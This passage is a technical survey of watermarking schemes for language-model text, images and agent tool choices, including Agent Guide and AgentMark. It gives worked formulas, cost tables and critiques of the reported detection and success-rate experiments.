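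$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1}{3T\lambda^2\alpha^2}}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{\log m}\left(\frac{m}{m+1}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of distinct tokens in the test and α is the average entropy among the sampled tokens, using natural logarithms. With four samples that always differ, 50 tokens guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.93. If one option has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the same formula gives only 0.22, which guarantees nothing because random guessing already achieves 0.5.

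They tested the scheme on 5,233 prompts with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used texts of 25 to 250 tokens. The table gives the AUROC for three chunk lengths.

| Chunk length | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.978 |
| 10 tokens | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.982 |
| 50 tokens | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

Longer chunks weaken the watermark, particularly with few candidates, because a text of the same length then contains fewer selections. Adding more candidates soon stops helping. With one-token chunks, 1,024 candidates did no better than 16.

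For comparison, the green-list watermark reached 0.970 with a boost of 2. The sampling scheme preserved quality reasonably well. With 50-token chunks and 32 candidates, a Gemini model chose the watermarked answer over the generating model's most likely answer 47 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary random samples.

However, the watermark was fragile. In the same configuration, replacing a tenth of the tokens at random cut the AUROC from 0.942 to 0.855, and paraphrasing with Gemini cut it to 0.511.

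### Applying the scheme to tool calls

Bahri and Wieting tested prose, where two samples of any length almost always differ. A tool call can come out identical every time. The winner's average score shows how much this matters. It depends only on how often each candidate occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{winner}}] = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{m+c_i}$$

Four distinct candidates give $4 \times 1/5 = 0.8$, compared with 0.5 for an unmarked choice. Four identical candidates give $4/8 = 0.5$, so the step carries no signal. If the model makes one particular call with probability 0.9, four samples are all identical about 66 per cent of the time.

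The next table shows averages over all possible sets of four samples and the number of steps needed for an expected z-score of 4. The calculations assume that the model's choice of tool determines the rest of the call.

| The model's choice | Winner's average score | Steps for an expected z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four samples that always differ | 0.80 | 15 |
| Three tools at 67, 24 and 9 per cent | 0.63 | About 80 |
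| Two tools at 90 and 10 per cent | 0.55 | About 630 |

The travel agent might make 80 tool choices in a few dozen customer requests, so the middle case is practical. If an agent's choice at each step is nearly certain, the log would need to be hundreds of steps long.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a fresh random score at every step. The scheme computes scores from the generated text, not the prompt, so identical calls always receive the same score. Suppose the key gives "search" a score of 0.9 and "book" 0.3, and the model is equally likely to choose either. With four samples, the scheme picks "search" whenever it appears among them, which is 94 per cent of the time instead of 50. The scheme preserves the model's probabilities only on average over many keys. Repeated calls also don't strengthen the evidence of the watermark, since the test counts each run of tokens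 once.

The company could vary the scores by hashing the previous action along with the call. The test would then require that action to be in the log, and a missing entry would make the next step's score unusable.

A provider's own watermark might also make the samples more alike. Bahri and Wieting point out that an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which also replaces random choices with keyed ones, can produce only one text for each prompt. SynthID-Text keeps some randomness because it draws the tournament's entrants at random. Anthropic gives no figure for how much a watermarked Claude model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a customer would have to measure this before relying on choosing among samples.

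### What the extra samples cost

With four candidates per step, an agent run that needed 100 model calls needs 400. The customer pays for four times as much output and usually four times as much input, although caching can make the repeated input cheaper. The wrapper can send the four requests at the same time, but it has to wait for the slowest.

The wrapper must also hold back all four tool calls until it has chosen one, or the customer may end up with four bookings. It cannot hold back Anthropic's own web search, so if each of the four requests triggers a search, Anthropic runs and bills all four, and three of the results go unused.

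Chunking costs much more. The table assumes a prompt of 10,000 tokens, an answer of 300 and four candidates per selection.

| Method | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Choosing among whole answers | 4 | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| Chunks of 50 tokens | 24 | 243,000 | 1,200 |
| Chunks of 10 tokens | 120 | 1,217,400 | 1,200 |

Hidden reasoning would add to the output in every row, because the model may reason again for each request. Chunks also have to run one after another, so the customer waits 30 times for 30 chunks. Bahri and Wieting suggest a cheaper variant: the customer draws one answer from the expensive model and has a cheap model paraphrase it $m$ times. The paraphrases may share many runs of tokens, which weakens the mark, and the final text comes from the cheap model.

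### Chunks without prefill

The chunked version doesn't work as designed for a single long answer from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, because it needs prefill to continue from the winning text and neither model supports it. A customer could paste the text so far into a new message and ask the model to carry on, but the model might repeat a sentence, change the tone or comment on the request. Even when it continues smoothly, it is answering a different prompt, so the scheme preserves the probabilities for that prompt, not the original one.

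An agent's run, however, is already divided into steps. The wrapper can draw four candidates for the next tool call, run the one it selects, and add that call and its result to the conversation history. The model then chooses its next step from that history, without any prefill. This should also satisfy the rules on stored reasoning, as long as the wrapper doesn't mix parts of different candidates. The wrapper makes one selection per step, as in the calculation for tool calls above.

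The customer-facing message at the end of the run is also selected only once, however long it is. One choice among four candidates provides too little signal to identify a single message.

### A test on a closed image model

Image models are a good test of choosing among whole outputs, because customers can't request part of an image. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) applies such a scheme through OpenAI's closed GPT Image API, using only samples.

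Their method scores what an image shows instead of its exact pixels. A separate neural network, the encoder, turns each candidate image into a list of numbers, and a hash reduces the list to a short code, such as four bits. Similar images tend to share a code. The scheme uses a secret key to score each code and picks the winner with the same correction for repeats that Bahri and Wieting use. It then returns a random candidate with that code.

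Yossef and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.815 for single GPT images and 0.978 for batches of five, using eight candidates per image. The method worked without access to the model's internals. Eight candidates gave 0.802 and 0.938 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model, but these small differences mean little because the experiments were separate. With 32 candidates on the open model, the AUROC rose to 0.920 for one image and 1.000 for ten. Three methods that act inside the image generator reached 1.000 on single images.

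Part of that gap is unavoidable. Yossef and colleagues prove that a detector for any scheme that picks one of $N$ independent, unaltered outputs must satisfy

$$\text{true positive rate} \le N \times \text{false positive rate}$$

If the test flags the chosen output, it would have flagged at least one of the $N$ ordinary outputs it was chosen from, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times the false positive rate. A company that draws four candidates and accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of unmarked messages can therefore detect at most 4 per cent of its marked ones, whatever scoring rule it uses.

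The company can get around the limit by pooling outputs. Five messages with four candidates each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, so at a 1 per cent false alarm rate the limit no longer restricts detection of the whole batch. The company has to know that all five messages came from the same source, which is plausible for a rival's product or a single account.

Yossef and colleagues also tested the effect of reusing one key. On the open model with eight candidates, they measured the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. It was 4.75 between marked and unmarked images, compared with 4.64 between two unmarked sets. The variety of images from the same prompt fell by 0.5 per cent. Those prompts left the model plenty of freedom, so the result is weak evidence that reusing a key would have as little effect on an agent that repeatedly chooses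 between the same two tools.

One advantage of scoring an agent's calls by meaning is that two calls that book the same flight but list the fields in a different order could share a code, so a rival could not remove the mark by reordering the fields. But the scheme would have fewer distinct candidates to choose from, because candidates that differ only in wording would count as repeats.

### Rewriting the text or instructing the model

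A developer can also mark text after the model has written it. Bahri and Wieting describe two such methods. A 2023 method by Yang and colleagues replaces certain words with synonyms, while PostMark, from 2024, derives a list of words from the meaning of the text and has a language model work them in. Both need only the finished text, not prefill or repeated sampling. Neither is distribution-preserving, and PostMark often makes the text much longer. A developer can instead put the mark in the prompt, for example by telling the model to prefer words from a secret list. This needs no extra samples, but the model may follow the instruction unevenly, and anyone who extracts the prompt learns the secret. All three approaches are for prose. If a tool is called `book`, replacing its name with the synonym `reserve` would break the call.

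## Agent Guide: tilting the choices an agent says it might make

Huang and colleagues introduced Agent Guide, the first watermark aimed at an agent's decisions, in April 2025. The wrapper asks the model how likely it is to take each action on a list, uses a secret key to tilt those probabilities towards some of the actions, and then picks the action itself. This requires only one answer per step, whereas a developer who marks an agent by choosing among samples pays for several, which may all be identical.

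Huang and colleagues wanted to prove ownership of copied agents and to trace harmful ones, such as an agent that poses as a celebrity and promotes a fake charity. Such an agent may do most of its damage by repeatedly sharing a post, so a watermark in its text alone would miss much of what it does.

Agent Guide works outside the model because most agents call a ready-made one, such as GPT-4 or DeepSeek, through an API. Even where retraining is possible, it is expensive and would not let each agent have its own watermarking strategy.

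### One round

The wrapper keeps a description of the agent's personality, a fixed list of actions and a memory of what the agent has done. Suppose Alice, a social media agent, sees a travel post. The wrapper sends the model this event, the list and the memory, and the model writes a probability for each action: 0.4 for bookmarking, 0.3 for tagging and 0.3 for liking.

The wrapper then combines the secret key with the number of the round to pick a favoured subset of the actions. The key and round number also set the size of the subset and the strength of the tilt, γ, with a minimum for each so that no round is too weak. (In the green-list scheme, γ stood for the green share of the vocabulary.) The wrapper multiplies the probability of every favoured action by 1 + γ and rescales the whole list to add up to 1:

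$$p''(b) = \frac{p(b)\,(1+\gamma\,[b \text{ is favoured}])}{1+\gamma q}$$

Here $q$ is the total probability of the favoured actions before the tilt, and the square bracket equals 1 for a favoured action and 0 for any other. If γ is 0.5 and bookmarking is the only favoured action, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The probabilities now add up to 1.2, so rescaling makes them 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

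Next, the wrapper draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.5, Alice bookmarks the post; between 0.5 and 0.75, she tags it; and above 0.75, she likes it. The wrapper passes the chosen action to the model, which writes the details, such as the tag to use. The event, the choice and the details go into the memory for the next round.

To test a log, the key holder works out each round's favourites and counts the rounds in which the agent chose one. The z-statistic is the same as for green tokens, with rounds in place of tokens. The test needs the key, the list of actions and the choices in order, but not the model or the probabilities it wrote.

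### Moving the random draw into the wrapper

In an ordinary tool call, the provider's server samples tokens that name the next action. In Agent Guide, those tokens list possible actions with a number for each, and the developer's own code then draws the action the agent takes. The developer can therefore change the odds, or replace the ordinary random number with a keyed one, no matter which sampling settings the provider has removed.

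This arrangement needs no token probabilities, logit bias or prefill, so it can be used even with the most closed flagship models. It takes two requests per decision, one for the agent's stated probabilities and one for the details of the chosen call. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5.1, reject forced tool calls, which can complicate the second request. The developer then has to either instruct the model to make the chosen call and check that it did, or ask for the details as text and build the call in the wrapper.

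Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that language models cannot reliably choose at random according to probabilities they know, which is a reason to move the draw even without a watermark. They asked Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked server C 70 per cent of the time and server D 0.1 per cent. An attacker who noticed this could target server D and succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against an evenly random patrol. In their other tests, changing the temperature did not fix the problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when they had to produce each random sample in a separate request.

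Gu and colleagues point out that standard agents trained by reinforcement learning leave the random choice of action to an external sampler. A wrapper can do the same for a language model, with or without a watermark, by sampling from the probabilities the model writes. The agent's choices will then follow those probabilities accurately, though the probabilities may differ from the model's real tendencies.

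### How much evidence the tilt provides

Suppose Alice writes the same probabilities in every round, one of the three actions is the favourite each time, and γ is 0.5. The table shows her percentage chance of each action.

| Favoured action | Bookmarking | Tagging | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Bookmarking | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Tagging | 34.8 | 39.1 | 26.1 |
| Liking | 34.8 | 26.1 | 39.1 |
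| Average of the three tilted rounds | 39.9 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

Without the watermark, a third of the agent's choices would be hits. With it, the rate is the average of 50.0, 39.1 and 39.1 per cent, or about 43 per cent. After 100 rounds, the key's holder can expect about 42.8 hits, compared with 33.3 by chance. The standard deviation is 4.7, so the z-score is about 2.0, rising to about 3.5 after 300 rounds.

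A marked log of 100 rounds has an expected z of 2.0. If the owner counts anything above 2 as a detection, they will detect such a log only about half the time, because the number of hits varies. With 300 rounds, they will detect it about nine times in ten.

Someone who only counted Alice's actions would not notice the watermark, because the averages in the last row are almost the same as her original probabilities. The watermark is in when she takes each action, and it stays hidden only if the favourites change unpredictably.

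The method also yields less evidence per round when the agent strongly favours one action. If the model gives one action a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the hit rate rises only from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent, and the owner needs about 1,300 rounds to reach an expected z of 2.

### Why the favourites must change every round

The test assumes that an unmarked agent picks a favoured action a third of the time, although nobody knows its real preferences. *Agent Guide* calculates this rate by dividing the number of favoured actions by the number on the list. The justification is the same as for the green list. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) states, for tokens, that the favoured set is independent of what an unmarked source chose. If the key picks one action in three at random, whichever action the agent took has a one-in-three chance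 of being the favourite. Even an agent that bookmarks every post will hit the favourite in about a third of the rounds.

That reasoning fails if the favourite stays the same. Suppose the key always favours bookmarking. An unmarked agent that bookmarks 40 per cent of posts will score about 120 hits in 300 rounds, when the expected number is 100. Its z is 2.4, so the owner accuses an innocent agent. Text watermarks that use a single green list for every position have a similar weakness because the same word always has the same colour, which *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) describes as a major dependence between tokens.

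Picking favourites at random but reusing each for several rounds keeps the average hit rate at a third but makes the hits come in clumps. Suppose the key picks a new favourite only every ten rounds and the agent bookmarks everything. Its number of hits in 100 rounds will be a multiple of ten. The standard deviation is then 14.9, not the 4.7 it would be if the rounds were independent, and this unmarked agent will score above 2 about 21 per cent of the time.

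*Agent Guide* picks favourites separately for each round, which avoids both problems within one long run. Both problems return when an owner pools many short runs, because the round numbers start again at 1. The travel agent from the earlier examples begins almost every task with a search. If the key favours "search" in round 1, 100 tasks produce about 100 hits in that round whether or not the agent carries the watermark, and if it favours "pay", they produce none.

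*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) measured the same kind of error in text. Repeated phrases pushed the false positive rate above the test's stated rate, and counting each repeated phrase only once corrected it. For agents, *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise removes decisions that share the same keyed input before adding up the evidence. An owner could also mix a task number into the key, as long as the log records that number.

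### The social media experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the method on simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download a post. They created six personalities by combining two activity levels with three moods (calm, joyful and sad). Each personality made 50 choices, and the researchers ran the experiment twice with the watermark and twice without. The key favoured at least three actions per round, with a γ of at least 0.5. A z above 2 counted as a detection.

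All 12 marked runs passed, with z between 3.96 and 4.81. Those scores correspond to 39 to 42 hits in 50 rounds, compared with 25 expected by chance.

A γ of 0.5 cannot explain results that strong. If three favourites out of six start with half the probability, that tilt raises their share to 60 per cent, which gives 30 hits and a z of 1.4, below the threshold. The marked agents chose a favourite 81 per cent of the time, which would require the tilt to multiply the odds of a favourite by roughly 4.4 or more, meaning a γ of at least 3.4. Huang and colleagues report the minimum strength but not the strength they used. The experiment therefore shows that a strong tilt is detectable within 50 rounds, but gives little evidence about a gentle one.

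Agent Guide suggests that active users scored slightly higher because they interact more often. But every user made 50 choices, and the gap is only four hits in 300, so it could easily be chance.

The test flagged none of the 12 unmarked runs as watermarked. Huang and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate is below 5 per cent, and in theory it should be about 1.6 per cent for a run of this length. Twelve runs are too few to confirm either figure, because a test with a true rate of 20 per cent would still have about a 7 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 12 runs. By comparison, *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) checked the false positive rates of text watermarks on 100,000 Wikipedia passages under each of ten keys.

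The unmarked scores are also a little too high. None is below zero, and together they amount to 332 hits in 600 rounds, where chance predicts 300. If the rounds were independent, an excess this large would occur in only about one in 200 experiments. The published scores may omit minus signs. Another possible cause is that all the runs used the same key, 2025, and the same 50 round numbers. If the favourites for those rounds happened to match what these users liked doing, every run would have had the same advantage. Repeating the experiment with many keys would show whether the key was the cause.

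### Short lists, missing records and changed choices

Wang and colleagues found only one earlier agent watermark, evidently Agent Guide. They object that it relies on probabilities written as text and was tested on only six actions in single-step tasks. They argue that real agents usually derive their actions from logits and work through many steps. The objection about logits applies only to developers who run their own models.

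The other two points are harder to answer. An agent with 200 tools would have to write 200 numbers before every action, or write a shortlist that might leave out a tool it needs. The experiments also could not show whether the watermark makes an agent worse at its job. Each simulated user made 50 choices while browsing social media, but no choice could ruin a later one, and liking a post instead of bookmarking it was not a failure.

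An and colleagues show that because the test depends on round numbers, a single missing record makes the detector compare every later choice with the wrong favourites. Suppose Alice's log of 100 rounds has lost its 20th entry. The first 19 choices still line up, but the other 80 match the favourites only by chance, and the expected z falls from 2.0 to 0.4. If 5 per cent of a 300-round log is missing at random, on average only about 18 choices come before the first gap. A log that stores the original round number with each choice avoids this problem, unless someone renumbers it. When An and colleagues retested Agent Guide with three small open models, its z stayed below 2 in all nine settings, even with complete logs.

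Round numbers also repeat in every run. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* that an observer with many logs could therefore learn which actions the key makes more likely at each step and forge the watermark.

The most basic difficulty is that the tilt leaves evidence only by changing what the agent does. In the worked example the hit rate rises by about 9 percentage points, so at least that share of Alice's choices must differ from what she would otherwise have chosen. In the social media experiments the rise was 31 points, or about 15 changed choices in 50. Gao and colleagues, who call the method "a red-green rule lifted to the decision level", argue that the tilt is most damaging where only one tool is right.

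The damage depends on the strength of the tilt. Suppose an agent needs 20 correct tool choices in a row, and at each step it gives the right tool a probability of 98 per cent and two wrong ones 1 per cent each. Without a tilt, drawing from those probabilities produces at least one wrong choice in 33 per cent of tasks. Tilting towards one favourite per step raises that to 35 per cent with a γ of 0.5, and to 52 per cent if the tilt multiplies the odds by 4.4, as the social media results imply. *AgentMark*, a 2026 attempt by Huang and colleagues to mark an agent's choices without changing the odds, reports that success on one set of simulated household tasks fell from 89.5 to 78.8 per cent under a tilt that multiplied the odds by 7.4.

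## AgentMark: embedding an identifier without changing the odds

Huang and colleagues proposed AgentMark in January 2026. As in Agent Guide, the wrapper gets stated probabilities from the model and picks the action itself. But AgentMark leaves those probabilities unchanged and hides the watermark in the random draw.

AgentMark also embeds a number, called a payload, in the log, whereas Agent Guide's test can only show whether a log has the mark. Eight bits can distinguish 256 agents, so the travel company could give each corporate customer's agent its own number and trace a disputed log to a specific agent.

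### Hiding bits in a coin toss

Suppose the model gives the actions "book" and "search" a probability of 50 per cent each. An ordinary wrapper would pick one at random. AgentMark's wrapper takes the next bit of the identifier and flips it or leaves it alone, depending on a random-looking bit from its secret key. The agent books if the result is 0 and searches if it is 1. The key bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent books half the time whatever the identifier is. The choices look random to anyone without the key, which is needed to undo the flip and read the identifier's bit.

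This works only when the options are equally likely. If the model had given "book" an 80 per cent chance, choosing this way would cut that to 50. AgentMark therefore splits any set of probabilities into groups whose members have equal chances. The technique comes from steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking content, and is part of a general design that Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *A Framework for Designing Provably Secure Steganography*.

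### Splitting unequal odds into equal shares

The wrapper sorts the actions from most to least likely. The first group contains only the top action, the second the top two, and so on. A group's chance of being picked is the number of actions in it times the difference in probability between its last action and the next one down the list.

If book, search and pay have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The three groups therefore have chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The table shows how each group divides its chance among its members.

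| Group | Chance of the group | Book | Search | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Book, search | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Book, search, pay | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The totals in the last row match the model's stated probabilities, and they do so for any list. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge \dots \ge p_n$ be the sorted probabilities, and set $p_{n+1} = 0$. The wrapper picks group $k$ with probability $q_k = k\,(p_k - p_{k+1})$. Action $i$ belongs to group $i$ and every larger group, and it has a chance of $1/k$ inside group $k$. Each of these groups therefore adds $q_k/k$, which equals $p_k - p_{k+1}$, to the action's overall chance. The total is

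$$P(i) = (p_i - p_{i+1}) + (p_{i+1} - p_{i+2}) + \dots + (p_n - p_{n+1}) = p_i$$

because everything between $p_i$ and $p_{n+1}$ cancels, and $p_{n+1}$ is 0.

### One step from start to finish

The wrapper hashes its secret key together with the step's context, which can include the step number, the latest observation and the recent history. The hash seeds a pseudorandom number generator, so anyone with the key and the same context can reproduce the numbers.

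Suppose the first number is 0.62. The three groups occupy the ranges from 0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 1, so the wrapper picks the group with all three actions. It then uses bits to choose among these actions, which have the codes 0, 10 and 11. It reads one bit, and reads a second only if the first is 1.

A second keyed number determines which code belongs to which action by rotating the list. If this number is 0.5, the list rotates by one place, so 0 means search, 10 means pay and 11 means book. If the next two bits are 1 and 0, the agent pays.

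The rotation is equally likely to be zero, one or two places, so any code falls on each action a third of the time. Each action in a group therefore has the same chance of being chosen whatever bits the wrapper embeds, as the proof requires. The generator's numbers only look random, so the guarantee holds against observers who cannot tell them from truly random ones. Huang and colleagues also scramble the bits with the key before using them, in case the payload has an obvious pattern.

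To read the log later, the verifier needs the action, the stated probabilities, the context and the key. The verifier repeats the hash, finds the same group and rotation, sees that the agent paid, and reads off 10.

A method that preserves the odds also preserves the chance of a bad action. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to book a ticket. The model gives check-in a probability of 12 per cent, and the keyed draw selects it. A wrapper that sampled from the same list without a watermark would choose check-in just as often.

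### How much a choice can carry

A group of one carries no bits, and a group of two carries one. In a group of three, random bits produce the one-bit code half the time and a two-bit code the other half, for an average of 1.5. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected capacity is

$$0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1.5 = 1.1 \text{ bits}$$

The capacity formula in the AgentMark paper gives about 1.67 bits for a group of three, and thus 1.2 bits for this choice. That formula must be slightly wrong, because a choice among three equal options can carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The paper's algorithm gives 1.5 bits for a group of three.

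Now suppose the model is nearly certain, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The group weights are 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, so the wrapper picks the group containing only the top action 91 per cent of the time, and then it embeds nothing. On average, it embeds about 0.11 bits per step. An agent would need about 150 such choices to embed 16 bits, compared with about 15 in the previous example.

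Both figures are below the entropy of the choice, which is 1.49 bits in the first case and 0.32 in the second. The difference is the randomness the wrapper uses to pick a group, which carries none of the payload. This loss is proportionally larger when the model is nearly certain.

### When the same context comes back

The proof averages over the secret randomness, but given the same key, context and list of probabilities, the wrapper always makes the same choice. This matters only when a context repeats, which happens often with agents.

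In their social media experiments, Huang and colleagues define the context by the agent's last three actions. On a platform with six possible actions, that allows only 216 contexts. If an agent has done nothing three times in a row and the key makes it do nothing again, its last three actions are the same as before. If the key depends only on those actions, the agent stays idle until the model changes its stated probabilities.

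Including the step number in the context prevents such a loop within one run, but the same combinations can still recur in other runs. This exposes this type of watermark, like Agent Guide, to the forgery that Rahaman and colleagues describe.

### Recovering the identifier from the steps that survive

AgentMark makes every embedded bit carry information about the whole identifier. It would be simpler to write the identifier's bits in order and repeat them, but the number of bits varies from step to step, so if a log lost a step, the verifier would no longer know which bit comes next.

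For each bit it embeds, the wrapper uses the key to pick a random subset of the identifier's bits. It embeds their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If $m$ is the identifier and $a$ is a row of zeros and ones that marks the chosen bits, the embedded bit is

$$y = a \cdot m \pmod 2$$

For example, if the identifier is 101, one step might embed the parity of bits 1 and 2, which is 1. Another might embed the parity of bits 2 and 3, also 1, and a third the parity of all three bits, which is 0. The first and third results differ, so bit 3 must be 1. The second result then implies that bit 2 is 0, and the first implies that bit 1 is 1.

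Any three independent equations would have worked equally well, so the number of equations that remain matters, not which steps are missing. For an identifier of $L$ bits and $L + k$ random equations, the chance of a unique solution is at least $1 - 2^{-k}$. With eight bits and 16 equations, that is 99.6 per cent. This technique is called random linear network coding.

### Extra equations as checks

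Eight independent equations always have a solution for an eight-bit identifier, even if they come from an unmarked log. Extra equations test whether that solution is an identifier someone actually embedded. An unmarked log, or a marked one read with the wrong key, gives effectively random parities, so the solution satisfies each extra equation half the time. Eight extra equations reduce the chance of a false acceptance to about one in 256.

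To test whether the log carries a particular identifier, the verifier can check every equation against that identifier. Sixteen random equations would all agree with the identifier about one time in 65,000.

Huang and colleagues simulated false acceptances for a 128-bit identifier, with 1,000 trials for each number of extra equations. Unmarked logs were falsely accepted in 60.6 per cent of trials with no extra equations, 22.7 per cent with two, 7.0 with four, 1.1 with six and 0.4 with eight. Wrong keys gave similar results. Even with no extra equations, the rate is below 100 per cent because some of the 128 random equations usually repeat information from others and so already serve as checks.

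There were no false acceptances with 14 or more extra equations. Theory predicts a rate of about one in 16,000 with 14, so 1,000 trials were too few to confirm it. The simulation also used random parities instead of logs from real unmarked agents. In a real log, two steps with the same context, probabilities and action produce the same equation twice. The second copy always agrees with the first, so a verifier who counts it as a separate check will overestimate the evidence.

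### Success with and without the watermark

Huang and colleagues compared AgentMark with an unwatermarked agent and with one whose watermark biased its choices. At each step, the biased watermark uses a key to choose half of the available actions and adds 2 to their logits, which multiplies their odds by 7.4.

The AgentMark paper uses two benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, such as finding an apple, cooling it in the fridge and putting it on a table. Its tasks are split into a familiar set and an unfamiliar set. The model for these tasks was DeepSeek-Chat, which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers through an API. ToolBench asks an agent to answer requests by calling real web services. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and AgentMark's capacity.

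| Benchmark | Runs per method | No watermark | Biased | AgentMark | Bits per step | Bits per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 420 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 89.3 | 1.19 | 25.5 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 402 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| ToolBench | 450 | 59.9 | 58.5 | 59.7 | 0.49 | 4.93 |

AgentMark's success rates are within a percentage point of the baseline on all three sets. A small drop in success could still have gone undetected. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 4 points on the familiar household tasks and 6 on ToolBench.

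The paper's main argument against tilting is the loss of more than 10 points under the biased watermark, but that figure does not match the detailed results. On the familiar set, the biased agent's success rates for ALFWorld's six task types were 96.2, 100.0, 94.4, 82.0, 93.8 and 60.6 per cent. Their unweighted average is 87.8, not the reported 78.8. The baseline's six rates average 91.0, so the loss calculated this way is about 3 points. The overall rates could be weighted by the number of tasks of each type, but no weighting gives both 89.5 for the baseline and 78.8 for the biased agent.

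Of the six task types, the biased watermark reduced success most on the longest, which requires moving two objects. Success there fell from 78.5 to 60.6 per cent, and successful runs took 39.5 steps instead of 31.9. On tasks that require cooling an object, success fell from 89.7 to 82.0 per cent. It rose on two of the other four types and fell by less than a percentage point on the remaining two. This fits the idea that a bias does most damage over many steps. AgentMark scored 77.6 per cent on the two-object tasks, close to the baseline of 78.5.

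The prompts for ALFWorld included a short recipe for each type of task, such as taking the object to the microwave before delivering it. An agent that had to work out its own plan might produce different probabilities and therefore a different capacity.

### How many tasks an identifier needs

An eight-bit identifier with eight extra equations needs 16 embedded bits. At 4.93 bits per ToolBench task, that takes 3.2 tasks on average, so the owner must pool the logs of at least four. If 30 per cent of the steps are missing, five tasks are enough on average. A 128-bit identifier with eight extra equations would take about 28 complete tasks. A single typical ALFWorld task carries enough bits for the eight-bit identifier.

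Capacity depends heavily on the model and on how it writes out its probabilities. Ji and colleagues estimated a capacity of 1.01 to 1.51 bits per step on ToolBench for five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at least twice what AgentMark achieved there.

AgentMark needs fewer steps than the biased watermark for similarly strong evidence. On the familiar household tasks, the biased agent chose a favoured action 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At that rate, an owner needs about 83 steps for an expected z-score of 4, which an unmarked log exceeds about three times in 100,000. AgentMark embeds 16 bits in about 13 steps, and an unmarked log would match one named identifier less than twice in 100,000. The verifier gets this extra evidence from the logged probabilities, which show what information each choice could have carried and which the biased watermark's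 test does not use.

An and colleagues ran AgentMark on three small open models and three benchmarks and found z-scores between −1.97 and 1.34, no different from those of unmarked agents. They acknowledge that AgentMark is not designed for this kind of yes-or-no test. A fair test would have tried to decode the identifier.

### Simulated social media

Huang and colleagues also ran AgentMark in OASIS, a social media simulation, on two platforms, one modelled on Twitter and the other on Reddit. Each run had ten DeepSeek-Chat agents, five marked and five unmarked, and each agent took ten steps. The researchers repeated this until they had 100 trajectories per platform.

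A language model graded the agents on coherence, accurate memory, stable character, common sense and varied language. The marked agents scored about as well as the others, and the researchers could decode the identifier from most of their logs. These agents had no task to complete, so the experiment is a weaker test of usefulness than ALFWorld.

### The cost of stating every option

The reported overhead is close to zero. AgentMark added 0.10 seconds per step on the familiar ALFWorld tasks and saved 0.18 seconds on the unfamiliar ones, while token use changed by less than half a per cent. On ToolBench, each step used 6 per cent fewer tokens and took over a second less.

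These figures leave out the computation needed to make the model state its options, which is the most computationally demanding part of the method. The main text of the paper describes the baseline as an agent that picks its next action directly, but according to an appendix, the baseline also writes out probabilities. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the keyed draw, a few lines of ordinary code. It does not show how success compares with that of an agent that never states its options.

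The extra output could be large on ToolBench, because the model must write a probability and a full set of arguments for every candidate tool, including the option to finish. This lets the wrapper carry out whichever action it draws without a second request. If a call takes 20 tokens, the travel agent with three tools writes about 60 tokens of calls per step instead of 20. An agent with 200 tools would write 4,000, and the wrapper would discard nearly all of them. Agent Guide avoids this by requesting the arguments after the draw, but it needs a second request to do so.

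The wrapper also cannot mark a choice it does not make, such as a web search that the provider runs on its own servers.

### Using it alongside a text watermark

Text from agents on Claude or Gemini may already carry the provider's watermark, so AgentMark needs to work alongside it. Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark with SynthID-Text on 149 ToolBench trajectories. They decoded AgentMark's payload correctly every time and detected SynthID-Text in 96.6 per cent of the outputs.

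This result is unsurprising for AgentMark. A text watermark might lead the model to write a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, but the wrapper draws using the number the model wrote and logs it, so the verifier works with the same list of probabilities.

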